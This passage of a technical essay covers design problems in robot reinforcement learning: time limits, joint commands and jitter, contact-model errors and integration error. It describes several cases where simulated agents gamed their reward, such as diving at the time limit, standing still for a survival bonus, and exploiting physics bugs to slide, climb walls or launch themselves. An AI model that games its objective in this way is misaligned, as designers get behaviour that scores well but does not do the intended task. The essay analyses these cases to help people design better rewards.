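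They then trained policies for the Gym bodies with PPO, a widely used gradient-based method, using the same ten seeds throughout. One version received the remaining time as an additional observation. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds, this version hopped forward efficiently and then dived just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The body would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A dive at the end of a run also helped in the Learning to Run challenge, because in both cases no steps remained for the fall to disrupt.

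The steady walker in the invented example could use this trick too. If it walks for 960 steps and spends the last 40 on a dive, its return rises by 80, from $1000 + 1000b$ to $1080 + 1000b$. A dive alone earns less than a full episode of walking, so it helps only at the end. Whether it counts as a fault depends on the intended motion. A sprinter may reasonably lunge at the finish line, but the dive is a fault if the designer wants the robot to keep going.

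Ordinary PPO, without information about the time, didn't learn the final jump. When Pardo and colleagues also removed the discount, training became unstable, and on Hopper the policy could actively stay in place and collect the survival bonus. So a bonus of 1 can lead to standing still too, under a different algorithm and discount.

#### Separating a time-out from a fall

Most designers want a gait that could go on indefinitely and use a time limit only to give the learner fresh starts. In that case, the algorithm shouldn't treat the limit as if the body had fallen. Pardo and colleagues describe a correction for methods that estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward still to come from it. After each step, such a method moves its estimate towards a target $y$:

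$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the body has fallen} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\hat v(s')$ the estimated value of the next state. No reward follows a fall, so the target is $r$ alone. An episode interrupted in mid-stride could have produced more reward, so the second line also includes the discounted estimate of the next state's value.

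Without the correction, the algorithm uses the first line for both kinds of ending. Take a steady walker that earns 2 points per step, with a discount of 0.99. Its true value is 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. If episodes stop after 200 steps and the time-out counts as a fall, one target in 200 leaves out the future. The policy can't see the clock, so from its point of view every stride has a 1-in-200 chance of sudden death. The estimates then settle at about

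$$\frac{2}{1 - 0.99 \times \frac{199}{200}} \approx 134,$$

which undervalues staying upright by a third. With a limit of 1,000 steps the estimate is about 182, so the error is smaller but still there.

To test the correction, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2D on episodes of 300 steps and tested them on episodes of up to a million. The corrected version of PPO clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, even when ordinary PPO was trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. In another run, a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, which is over two hours of simulated time. Reda and colleagues later found large improvements with TD3 too, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the bodies that fall.

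The correction changes only how the learner treats an interruption, not the reward formula, the body or the physics. It removes the reason for a last-second dive, because the estimate now includes the hopping that the dive would prevent. But it doesn't favour any style of hopping, so a strange gait that never falls benefits as much as a graceful one.

### Start and end rules for a working robot

Recent work on real robots often combines a wide range of starting states with strict rules for ending an episode. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy in simulation for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with an arm on its back. The robot had to follow requested speeds while using its arm, and sometimes one leg, to handle objects. An episode ended after 20 seconds or as soon as the robot's body touched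 the ground.

Each episode began from a random state. The body started at a height of 0.2 to 1.3 metres, tilted by up to 0.5 radians (about 29°) forward, backward or sideways, and already moving. The arm and leg joints could start anywhere in their range. Few of these starts resemble the upright pose of the benchmark bodies, so a policy that could walk only from that pose would have failed in most episodes.

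The reward could still have favored falling. The terms for following the requested speeds add up to at most 10.5 before scaling, while the penalty for a wrong body attitude is 120 times the squared error, so an error of 0.3 radians (about 17°) cancels the full reward for speed. An untrained robot could easily lean that far, and by the rule for negative rewards it would then do better to fall and end the episode. The trained robot walked, so this didn't prevent learning. Zhu and colleagues also started the penalties on joint motion and effort at zero and raised them over the first 10,000 training steps. They did this to speed up learning, but early in training it also makes ending the episode less advantageous.

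The researchers retrained the policy without a reward term that compared how long each foot spent on the ground and in the air. They kept the start and end rules fixed, so the experiment can't show what those rules contributed to the gait. With the term, the robot trotted on four legs and used a regular three-phase bounce on three. Without it, the robot bounced repetitively in both modes and kept falling in a test that required the arm and a raised leg to trace shapes. The wide range of starting states and the rule against body contact were not enough to produce a trot without that term.

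## Joint commands and control rate: vibration, jitter and full-torque motion

A policy can move a body only through its joint commands. The task specification fixes what a command means, how often the policy issues one and how much force it can apply, and these choices make some motions much easier to learn than others. They also help to explain why learned policies often shake the joints, or switch them between full force in opposite directions, when a smooth push would do. The return doesn't reveal this fault.

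### Torques and target angles

The five Gymnasium bodies take torques as commands. A command of 0.5 applies half the maximum torque at a joint until the next command arrives. Many systems in animation and robotics take a target angle for each joint instead, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a fixed formula that involves no learning, computes the torque:

$$\tau = -k_p\,(q - \bar q) - k_d\,\dot q .$$

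Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\bar q$ its target angle and $\dot q$ its speed. The term with $k_p$ pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the term with $k_d$ damps the movement. The designer chooses both constants. When Reda and colleagues compared the two kinds of command, their policy set target angles 60 times a second and the controller recomputed the torque 300 times a second.

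A policy that outputs target joint angles can hold the legs in a standing pose with a single constant command, whereas one that outputs torques must keep correcting the legs or they fold. Reda and colleagues found that target angles often sped up early learning but could lead to a lower final return. A policy could easily find constant targets that kept the body upright and then collect the survival bonus without moving. This problem was worst in Walker2D, so they first trained that policy from a wider range of starting poses and returned to the usual start once it had a basic gait. They also point out that the benchmark's rewards and starting poses were designed for torques, so the comparison may be unfair to target angles.

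A PD controller doesn't remove jitter by itself. If the target jumps by 0.1 radians, the torque jumps by $0.1\,k_p$, so a stiff joint passes on most of the shaking. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) describes a running robot whose hip stiffness is about 10 newton-metres per radian for forward swing and 100 for sideways movement. The same jump changes the torque by 1 newton-metre for forward swing and 10 for sideways movement. The robot's policy also outputs a torque that is added to the controller's, which the researchers expected to drive the soft joints more efficiently than target angles alone.

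### Control rate and torque limits

The control rate limits how fast a policy can shake a joint. A command that reverses at every step completes one cycle in two steps. HalfCheetah receives 20 commands a second, so it can vibrate at up to 10 hertz. Hopper and Walker2D receive 125 commands a second and can reach 62.5 hertz.

Designers often lower the control rate by repeating each command for several steps. Reda and colleagues varied the number of repeats on the Bullet bodies. Hopper and Walker2D learned best without repeats, Ant with each command held for two steps, and Humanoid with each held for three or four. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to the setting.

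They don't explain the differences, which probably come from two competing effects. Holding a command for longer delays corrections, which is dangerous for a body that falls easily, but it also makes random exploration more effective. If an untrained policy applies independent random torques, each held for a time $\Delta t$, the pushes partly cancel over a fixed period, and the typical net push is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Holding each command four times as long therefore doubles the typical net push, and the body is more likely to do something worth reinforcing. At a very high rate, random commands mostly make the joints tremble.

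Torque limits involve a similar compromise. Reda and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Farzad Abdolhosseini, who trained bodies with PPO after multiplying their default torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Higher limits gave higher returns. With lower limits, training got stuck more often, and below some point the body didn't walk at all. But Reda and colleagues warn that high limits can produce unnatural motion, since a strong body can throw itself about in ways a weaker one can't. They suggest, but did not test, starting with high limits so that the policy finds a working gait, then tightening them to make the gait more natural.

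### Why jitter costs so little

HalfCheetah's penalty for six full-strength commands is 0.6 per step, only 6% of the reward for running at 10 metres per second. A gait that used every joint at half strength would incur a penalty of 0.15 per step. To earn the same return as the full-strength gait, it would have to run at 9.55 metres per second, only 0.45 metres per second slower.

The same trade-off applies to each joint separately. Let $g$ be the future return gained per unit of command at one joint, and treat this gain as proportional to the command $a$. The best command maximizes

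$$g\,a - 0.1\,a^2, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1,$$

which gives $a = 5g$, cut off at the limits. Full strength is therefore best whenever $g$ is at least 0.2 in either direction. Since a metre of travel is worth 20 points, that is one centimetre of extra travel.

This means that a policy loses almost no reward by using large commands, whether steady or jittery, but it doesn't mean that jitter itself increases reward.

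This kind of vibration is an unnatural gait rather than a simulator exploit, because the motors supply the energy and the engine computes the resulting motion correctly. By contrast, some simulated soft robots vibrate with energy gained from errors in contact forces. However, the simulated motors don't overheat or wear out, so the policy isn't penalized for motion that would ruin a real machine.

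### Policies that use only extreme commands

Engineers have known since the 1950s that applying full force is sometimes the best way to control a system. The fastest way to bring a cart to a stop at a given point, for example, is to accelerate as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible. This is called bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use the same theory in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* to explain why learned policies so often drive joints to their limits.

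They consider a system in which the command has a linear effect on the motion, as a torque does in Newton's laws. If commands carry no cost, the best command is

$$a^* = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } g > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } g < 0, \end{cases}$$

with $g$ again the value of a little more command. Even a tiny benefit justifies full force. A cost proportional to the size of the command adds a third option, zero, for when the benefit is too small. Only a cost on the squared command generally makes intermediate values optimal, and the HalfCheetah calculation shows how little difference that makes when the cost has a small weight.

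Seyde and colleagues tested how much the benchmarks depend on intermediate commands by removing those commands. An ordinary policy draws each command from a bell curve that covers the whole range. Their policy could choose only the minimum or the maximum at each joint, which leaves 64 possible combinations for a body with six motors. They tried it with four learning algorithms on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies that runs on MuJoCo. The tasks included a running cheetah, a walking dog, a walking humanoid and a cart balancing a pole.

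The restricted policies generally scored about as well as the ordinary ones, and sometimes better. The paper shows this comparison in learning curves, not a table of final scores. One clear exception was the version of the cart task that penalizes large commands, where the restricted policy swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty for full force. To average half of the maximum torque, a restricted policy has to push forward on three steps out of four and backward on the fourth, so it necessarily jitters.

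To test whether ordinary policies behave the same way, the researchers also counted the commands that trained ones issued. On several tasks, including the walker and the four-legged runner, most commands were near the limits, although the policies could choose any value in between. A restricted policy trained to copy an ordinary one also did well on every task except the humanoid. So the ordinary policies were already close to bang-bang control, and the exact values of their remaining commands had little effect on the score.

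Restricted policies were also about as robust as ordinary ones to noisy, delayed or missing sensor readings, and to changes in mass and friction. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the body smooths the commands. If a torque accelerates a joint at $A$ and reverses every $h$ seconds, the joint swings through an angle of $Ah^2/4$. At 100 radians per second squared, the swing is only 0.14° when the torque reverses every hundredth of a second, but 3.6° when it reverses every twentieth of a second. A policy's commands can therefore jitter badly at a high control rate while the body, at least in a video, seems to move smoothly.

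### The spinning Reacher

Extreme commands can also stop a policy from learning anything useful. Irpan describes a failed run on Reacher, a two-part arm that must bring its tip to a target. The reward depends on the distance from tip to target, with a small penalty for control. The policy's random initial settings produced very large positive or negative commands, so the arm accelerated at close to its maximum and spun very fast.

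An arm that repeatedly spins past the target scores badly, and stopping would have earned more reward. But a small random change to one command barely slows a fast-spinning arm. The policy would have had to output several braking commands in a row to improve the reward, and it never did so in this run. Noise also has less effect on a command far beyond its limit, because the simulator still applies the maximum. The full-force motion was a local optimum here, whereas for Seyde and colleagues' walker it was close to the best solution.

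### Making the commands smoother

The most direct remedy is a reward penalty on the change from one command to the next. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. In simulation, a policy with a simple penalty on changes in command had the jerkiest motion but also the highest return for following the requested velocity, 39.02. With a reward that also penalized changes in the rate of change, joint acceleration in the legs fell from 44.6 to 16.8 radians per second squared, and the return fell to 36.02. The jerkiest policy therefore ranked first on the velocity reward alone, although actual tracking error differed little (0.28 against 0.30 metres per second).

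The paper's method replaces the penalty with limits on quantities such as joint acceleration and torque. As a joint approaches a limit in training, the episode becomes more likely to end, which would deprive the policy of future reward much as a fall does. The limits are far tighter for the arms than for the legs, with acceleration limited to 20 radians per second squared in the arms and 600 in the legs. The resulting policy had a return of 35.00. On the real robot, the average acceleration of the upper-body joints was 1.75, compared with 3.82 for the policy trained on the stronger penalty. The difference was smaller in the legs, at 10.72 compared with 11.37.

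*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) warns that if the smoothing term in the reward is weighted too heavily, a robot that should learn to jump may simply stand still. The paper also uses a filter between the policy and the motors to remove command changes faster than about 4 hertz. Because the filter comes after the policy, it also smooths random exploration during training. Without the filter, the robot still learned to jump in place, but it jittered and ended with a lower return. However, filters also slow the response to a push, as *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) points out.

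Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes the learning algorithm. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to give similar commands in similar states, and report that this cut the power consumption of a real quadrotor drone by almost 80%. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version that compares only consecutive states. The algorithm minimizes

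$$L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(s') \rVert^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is its usual training loss, $\mu(s)$ the policy's command in state $s$, and $s'$ the next state. The weight grows from zero to $\lambda$ as the number of training steps $k$ approaches the total $K$, so the policy can learn to move before it has to move smoothly.

These are their results with PPO and SAC, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged over ten training runs. The jitter score measures rapid changes in the commands, so a lower score means smoother commands.

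| Body and algorithm | Jitter, ordinary | Jitter, smoothed | Return, ordinary | Return, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1.464 | 0.127 | 1,411 | 2,973 |
| Hopper, PPO | 1.162 | 0.222 | 2,658 | 3,002 |
| Walker2D, PPO | 1.682 | 0.407 | 3,510 | 4,071 |
| Ant, SAC | 2.286 | 0.557 | 3,656 | 4,251 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1.507 | 0.259 | 2,656 | 3,046 |
| Walker2D, SAC | 1.268 | 0.419 | 4,189 | 4,714 |

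The gain in return clearly exceeds the uncertainty between runs only for Ant with PPO. Ahn and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that gave the smoothest policy without lowering the return much, so the preserved returns partly reflect that choice. Still, such a setting existed for all three bodies, so the ordinary policies' jitter was not necessary for their scores. On this evidence, the tasks are under-specified rather than misspecified with respect to smoothness. The penalty's timing also mattered, as SAC's return on Ant was only 2,572 when the full penalty applied from the start of training.

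### Jitter and heat in real motors

Smoothness matters more once a policy leaves the simulator. Ahn and colleagues trained policies in simulation to move a robot arm's tip to a target, then ran them on a real Franka arm. In simulation, ordinary PPO got within 10 cm and stayed there in every trial. On the real arm, it oscillated more and succeeded in 8.3% of trials, against 72.2% for the smoothed policy. They did not vary the simulated physics during training. Doing so might have helped both policies.

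*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that oscillating commands can also dramatically shorten component life. Panchal and colleagues want smooth motion for the same reason, but they measured the motion, not the wear. When their robot walked with a 1.2 kg weight in its hand, the operator had to step in to keep a baseline policy from becoming unstable, while the policy with limits needed no help.

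The windings of an electric motor heat up roughly with the square of the torque, so a motor that alternates between full torque in both directions heats as much as one that holds full torque in one direction, even though the alternating torque averages zero. HalfCheetah's penalty on squared commands is in effect a penalty on heating, but its weight is very small.

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) tested a four-legged robot carrying 3 kg at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. With an ordinary policy, a knee motor overheated after 7 minutes. When trained with a reward for keeping its motors cool, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain for a Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kg. Its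 motors overheated after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned policy, but with a heat-aware policy it walked 10 km in 174 minutes.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of jitter, because a smooth gait can also overheat a knee motor by loading it too heavily. Temperature is also awkward to include in a reward, because a motor takes minutes to heat up, while at 50 commands a second a discount of 0.99 shrinks a reward ten seconds away to almost nothing. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalized the temperature that the hottest motors would eventually reach if they kept working at their present rate. This predicted temperature changes within a single stride, so the policy could learn to spread the load between its motors without observing their temperature.

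## Contact errors: sliding, sinking into the floor and being launched

Joint commands move a body across the floor by making its feet push against the ground. In a simulation, the force with which the ground pushes back comes from the contact model, the rule a physics engine uses to compute forces between touching or overlapping bodies. Unlike a real floor, a simulated one can give a walker energy, and some learned motions depend on this.

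Real contact forces come from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic roughness, which no engine could simulate for a whole robot. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain that engines instead imitate two effects of contact: surfaces don't pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy.

### One time step of contact

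Most robotics engines follow roughly the sequence that Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) describe in *Contact Models in Robotics*. For a foot landing on the floor, one time step goes like this:

1. The engine checks which shapes overlap or nearly touch. For the foot and the floor, it records the distance between them (negative if they overlap), the points of contact and the direction that would separate them.
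2. It computes a separating force. The floor can push the foot up but can't pull it down, and it should push only while the two touch.
3. It adds friction along the surface. By Coulomb's law, friction can't exceed the separating force times a friction coefficient μ. A foot that presses down with 100 newtons at μ = 0.9 can resist 90 newtons before it slips. Once it slips, friction acts directly against the motion.
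4. It converts the forces into new speeds and moves every body at its new speed until the next time step.

The engine checks for overlap only once per time step. With a 10-millisecond step, a foot moving down at 2 metres per second can sink up to 2 cm into the floor before any force acts on it.

### Contact as a spring

The simplest contact model puts a spring between overlapping bodies. The spring pushes them apart with a penalty force of $k$ times the depth of the overlap, usually with some damping. A body resting on the floor sinks until the spring supports its weight, so a 1 kg body on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre sits about a millimetre deep. A stiffer spring reduces the sinking but makes the body more likely to be launched off the floor.

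Suppose a body of mass $m$ falls towards the floor at speed $v$, and the time step is $h$. If the body is just above the floor at one check, it can sink by up to $vh$ before the next. No force has slowed it down, so it still has all its kinetic energy. But the spring is now compressed, as if something had done work to push the body in, and it stores up to

$$E_{\text{spring}} = \tfrac12 k (vh)^2 .$$

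Dividing by the kinetic energy gives

$$\frac{\tfrac12 k (vh)^2}{\tfrac12 m v^2} = \frac{k h^2}{m}.$$

The speed cancels out of the ratio. With a mass of 1 kg and the same spring, the ratio is 0.01 at a time step of 1 millisecond and 4 at 20 milliseconds. At the longer step, the body gains up to four times its kinetic energy by landing, because it can sink twice as deep in one step as a continuous spring of this stiffness would have allowed.

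How much of this energy the body keeps depends on the next few steps. With no gravity or damping, a body at the full depth of $vh$ receives a push that changes its velocity by $4v$ in one 20-millisecond step. A fall at $v$ becomes a rise at $3v$, with nine times the original kinetic energy. This is more than the spring stored, because the engine applies the full-depth force for the whole step, even as the body rises out of the floor. If the body reaches the floor at a different moment within the step, it may leave at as little as a third of its original speed. Averaged over all possible moments, its final kinetic energy is about 3.4 times the original. A learning algorithm can exceed this average if the body can time its landings, since training reinforces whatever timing earns more reward.

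Damping removes some of the energy. A shorter time step helps more, because the ratio depends on the square of the time step, but it takes more computation.

### Hard constraints

An engine can avoid the spring by computing the exact force that leaves no overlap at the end of the step. Let $d$ be the distance between two surfaces, $v_n^+$ the speed at which they separate at the end of the step, and $f_n$ the separating force. The engine looks for a solution to

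$$0 \le \left(\frac{d}{h} + v_n^+\right) \perp f_n \ge 0 ,$$

where the symbol ⊥ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero. Either the surfaces end the step apart and exert no force, or they push on each other just hard enough to end up touching.

Bodies can still overlap, perhaps because they started that way or the engine didn't solve the previous step accurately. The condition then requires the overlap to disappear within one step. For an overlap of 1 cm and a time step of 1 millisecond, the bodies have to separate at 10 metres per second. They keep this speed after separating, so a body that was lying still, partly sunk into the floor, would fly about 5 metres into the air. Beker and colleagues warn that such corrections can cause large velocities and jitter. Bullet and an older engine, ODE, therefore remove only a set fraction of the overlap per step. At a fraction of 0.2,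 the body leaves the floor at 2 metres per second and rises about 20 cm.

Contact forces are also hard to compute accurately when many contacts affect each other. A common method, projected Gauss-Seidel, adjusts the force at one contact at a time and cycles through the contacts until the errors are small. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that Bullet's version can stop after a maximum number of cycles and return its current result. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1-gram cube, methods of this kind didn't converge and the cubes moved unrealistically.

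Some engines also simplify friction. Coulomb's law sets the same maximum friction in every direction, but a common shortcut limits it separately along two axes. Friction along a diagonal can then reach √2 (about 1.41) times the correct limit. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a cube across a plane with this model, it drifted sideways instead of going straight. A learned gait could get extra grip by pushing diagonally.

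### MuJoCo's softened constraints

MuJoCo, which simulates the standard Gymnasium bodies, takes a third approach. According to its documentation, it drops the strict rule that either the gap or the force must be zero. This makes the contact problem convex, so it has no false optima where a solver could get stuck, and MuJoCo can solve it quickly.

MuJoCo also adds a penalty on the contact forces themselves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows why this makes the floor soft. For a single body resting on the floor, the engine in effect chooses the force $\lambda$ that minimizes

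$$\tfrac12 A(\lambda - \lambda_0)^2 + \tfrac12 \rho \lambda^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the force needed to hold the body up, $A$ is one divided by its mass, and $\rho$ sets the penalty. The solution is

$$\lambda = \frac{A}{A+\rho}\,\lambda_0 .$$

If $\rho$ is a tenth of $A$, the floor at first supplies only 91% of the force needed, and the body sinks. As it sinks, the engine aims for a stronger upward acceleration,

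$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\,\dot\phi - k\,\phi ,$$

where $\phi$ is the constraint error, here the signed gap between the surfaces, and $\dot\phi$ its rate of change. The constants $b$ and $k$ determine how quickly the overlap should disappear without overshooting. Two newer simulators have adopted this scheme: Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* gives the same formula, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* lists MuJoCo's default time constant as 0.02 seconds.

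Le Lidec and colleagues argue that MuJoCo's force penalty has no physical basis and serves only to make the problem easier to solve. It also weakens friction. When they added this kind of softness to the contacts of a simulated four-legged robot and pushed it sideways, its feet oscillated along the floor instead of staying in place.

Dropping the strict rule causes a different problem for sliding bodies. In the basic form of the relaxed model, a contact that slides at speed $v_t$ also separates at $\mu v_t$. The separating force then does work at a rate of $f_n \mu v_t$, the same rate at which friction removes energy. The contact therefore loses no energy overall during that step, and the energy that should have turned into heat lifts the body instead. In the experiments of Le Lidec and colleagues, a sliding cube bounced and lost energy at the wrong rate. The floor can also push on the body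 from a distance of $h\mu v_t$. At HalfCheetah's engine time step of 10 milliseconds, with μ = 0.4 and a speed of 5 metres per second, that distance would be 2 cm.

A cheetah sliding on its back has contacts of this kind, but Irpan didn't measure whether the error helped the cheetah. Shorter time steps or slower sliding reduce the error, and Le Lidec and colleagues say researchers still disagree about whether it matters for robotics. In their tests, solving the exact contact problem came closest to the correct motion. However, Beker and colleagues say there is no known algorithm that can always solve this problem efficiently, so for now a designer who wants fast simulation has to accept some contact error.

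### Soft robots that shed their cells

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved the shapes of soft robots built from small cells of several materials. Lehman and colleagues describe a contact exploit that resulted. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with few cells and shorter ones for bodies with many, which it treated as less stable.

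The search reduced the robots to only a few cells. With the longer time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the collision. The engine then pushed those cells back up, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

The spring formula helps explain why shedding cells worked so well. For the same mass and stiffness, doubling the time step quadruples the energy available from a landing, and a lighter body raises the ratio further. The upward push accounts for the vibration but not directly for the drift, though a body that lands slightly off balance would probably turn part of each push into sideways motion.

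To patch the system, the researchers increased damping at the ground, which takes energy out of each bounce. They also raised the minimum body size, so the search could no longer reach the longest time steps by removing cells, and changed the time-step calculation so that bodies sank less deeply.

This exploit came from the time step as well as the contact model. The time step depended on the number of cells, so the search could make the physics less accurate by changing the body. A short time step for every robot would have removed that option, but it would also have used the computing time that the rule was meant to save.

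### Hooked legs and colliding corners

The leg-hooking walker in Code Bullet's video ran in Box2D. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes its slide to "phantom forces" that arose when one leg clipped into the other. Krakovna and colleagues' clip, an example of what they call a failure of abstraction, shows a blocky human figure gliding across the screen on its side with its legs folded into a W underneath it.

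When two legs push each other apart, the forces on them are equal and opposite. These forces cancel, so under correct physics they can't move the body's centre of mass unless something outside the body, such as the ground, pushes back. The slide may have happened because the engine computed forces between the legs that didn't cancel. Or the engine may have kept pushing the legs apart while the joints held them together, so that they shook against the ground and drove the body along, much like the soft robots. Neither source traces the forces, so the cause remains uncertain. A designer could set the engine to ignore contact between the legs, but then the legs could pass through each other.

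Sims ran into a related bug when he evolved creatures to jump. Lehman and colleagues report that a creature could strike the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way and trigger an error that threw it into the air. This is easier to recognise as an error, because clapping two parts of a body together can't lift the whole body. Sims had to fix the collision code before his creatures evolved other ways of moving.

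Collision detection is still unreliable near corners. On a flat face, the direction that separates two bodies is obvious, but near a corner a tiny change in position can switch that direction from upward to sideways. Beker and colleagues cite Erleben's comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test. A better force calculation can't fix these errors, because it starts from the wrong contact points or directions.

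### Walking up walls

NERO was a video game in which robot soldiers evolved while the game was running. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues write that during development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls.

Friction can hold a body on a vertical wall only while something presses the body against it. A robot that runs into a wall presses on it for a moment but cannot keep up that pressure as it climbs. Lehman and colleagues attribute the climbing to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine but do not describe the bug. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

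A fast body can also pass through a thin barrier without the engine detecting an overlap. At 10 metres per second and a time step of 20 milliseconds, a body moves 20 cm between checks, so it can be on one side of a 10 cm wall at one check and on the other side at the next. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2015 experiment by Jesús Higueras in which a genetic algorithm had to make a creature stick to the ceiling and scored it by its average height. The creature used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds. It's unclear from the entry whether it passed through the ceiling between checks.

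### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists four other behaviours from this project as exploits of the physics simulator, but some don't depend on a physics error.

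The hiders learned to remove the ramps from the play area. The list attributes this to abuse of the contact physics, so it is the clearest simulator exploit of the four.

The seekers found that they could run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward. This probably breaks physics too, but a ramp can legitimately turn forward speed into height. A seeker running at 3 metres per second that stopped pushing at the ramp could rise by at most

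$$\frac{v^2}{2g} = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 0.46\ \text{metres}.$$

Any extra height would have to come from the agent's own pushing or from an error in the contact forces. The list gives no speeds or heights, so a reader can't check which it was.

Seekers also learned to "surf" on boxes. They climbed onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' location. A person can't do this, because their feet would push the box backward as hard as they pushed themselves forward. But these agents move by applying a force directly to themselves, without pushing off anything. The engine may therefore have computed every contact correctly. The unrealistic part is the action space, the form of the agent's commands, which in effect gives each agent a jet engine. (Anyone with a jet engine can surf on a box.)

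In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. This breaks no law of physics. The designers expected the agents to stay in the play area, but without an explicit penalty for leaving, the reward gave them no incentive to stay.

A better contact model might therefore have stopped both ramp exploits, but it would have left box surfing and endless running untouched.

### Contact in newer simulators

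Many researchers now train robots in simulators that run thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor, which makes training much faster but doesn't remove contact errors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for robot hands and the simulation engines they use. Only two of those engines have papers that report how deeply bodies sink into each other. The paper on Isaac Gym, the most widely used simulator in the survey, doesn't contain the word "penetration". If a policy gained reward from this overlap, its published return wouldn't reveal it.

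A simulator's name may not identify its contact model. Isaac Lab, a successor to Isaac Gym, can run on the PhysX engine or on a version of MuJoCo's solver, and the two make different contact errors. Abuelsamen therefore recommends that papers state the solver as well as the simulator.

The choice of contact model matters less for walking than for holding an object, at least under ordinary control. Le Lidec and colleagues found that it hardly changed how well a simulated four-legged robot followed a requested speed on flat ground, and that the models diverged only on rough, slippery terrain. However, their controller planned its movements from a model of the robot instead of searching through millions of attempts for whatever earned the most reward, so the result doesn't show that a learned gait would avoid contact errors.

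The time step alone can determine whether a simulated hand can perform a task. Abuelsamen describes a test in which Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which the grip still held in each engine. That limit differed between engines by a factor of 500 and was highest in MuJoCo. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo, and they left open whether tuning would have helped the engines designed for games.

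Designers can also discourage overlap through the reward. NVIDIA's benchmark code for assembly tasks measures how deeply parts sink into each other and reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. The engine still allows overlap, but a policy gets less reward for exploiting it.

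## Integration and arithmetic errors: twitching, runaway speed and overflow

Even with perfect contact forces, a physics engine would move bodies slightly wrongly, because forces change continuously as a body moves and the engine computes them only at intervals. It approximates the motion in between, and the difference between this approximation and the true motion is the integration error. The error is usually too small to notice in slow, smooth movement, but in fast movement it can give a body energy that no muscle or motor produced. A search for speed will favour any motion that gains energy this way.

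### How a time step adds energy

The simplest way to advance a simulation is the explicit Euler method. It takes the position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ at the start of a step of length $h$, and computes

$$x' = x + h\,v, \qquad v' = v + h\,a .$$

Consider a limb that swings back and forth on a springy joint. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $\omega$ is the rate of swing in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians). Apart from a constant factor, its energy is $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$, which should never change. After one Euler step it becomes

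$$(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2 (x + h v)^2 = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right)\left(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2\right).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$, wherever the limb is in its swing. The factor always exceeds 1, so the errors can't average out. On a plot of $\omega x$ against $v$, the true motion follows a circle, while each Euler step moves along a tangent and lands outside the circle.

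At 20 radians per second and a time step of 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.04. After 100 steps, or one simulated second, the limb has about 50 times its original energy. The growth depends heavily on the rate of swing:

| Rate of swing (radians per second) | Cycles per second | Energy factor per step | Energy factor after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0004 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0025 | 1.28 |
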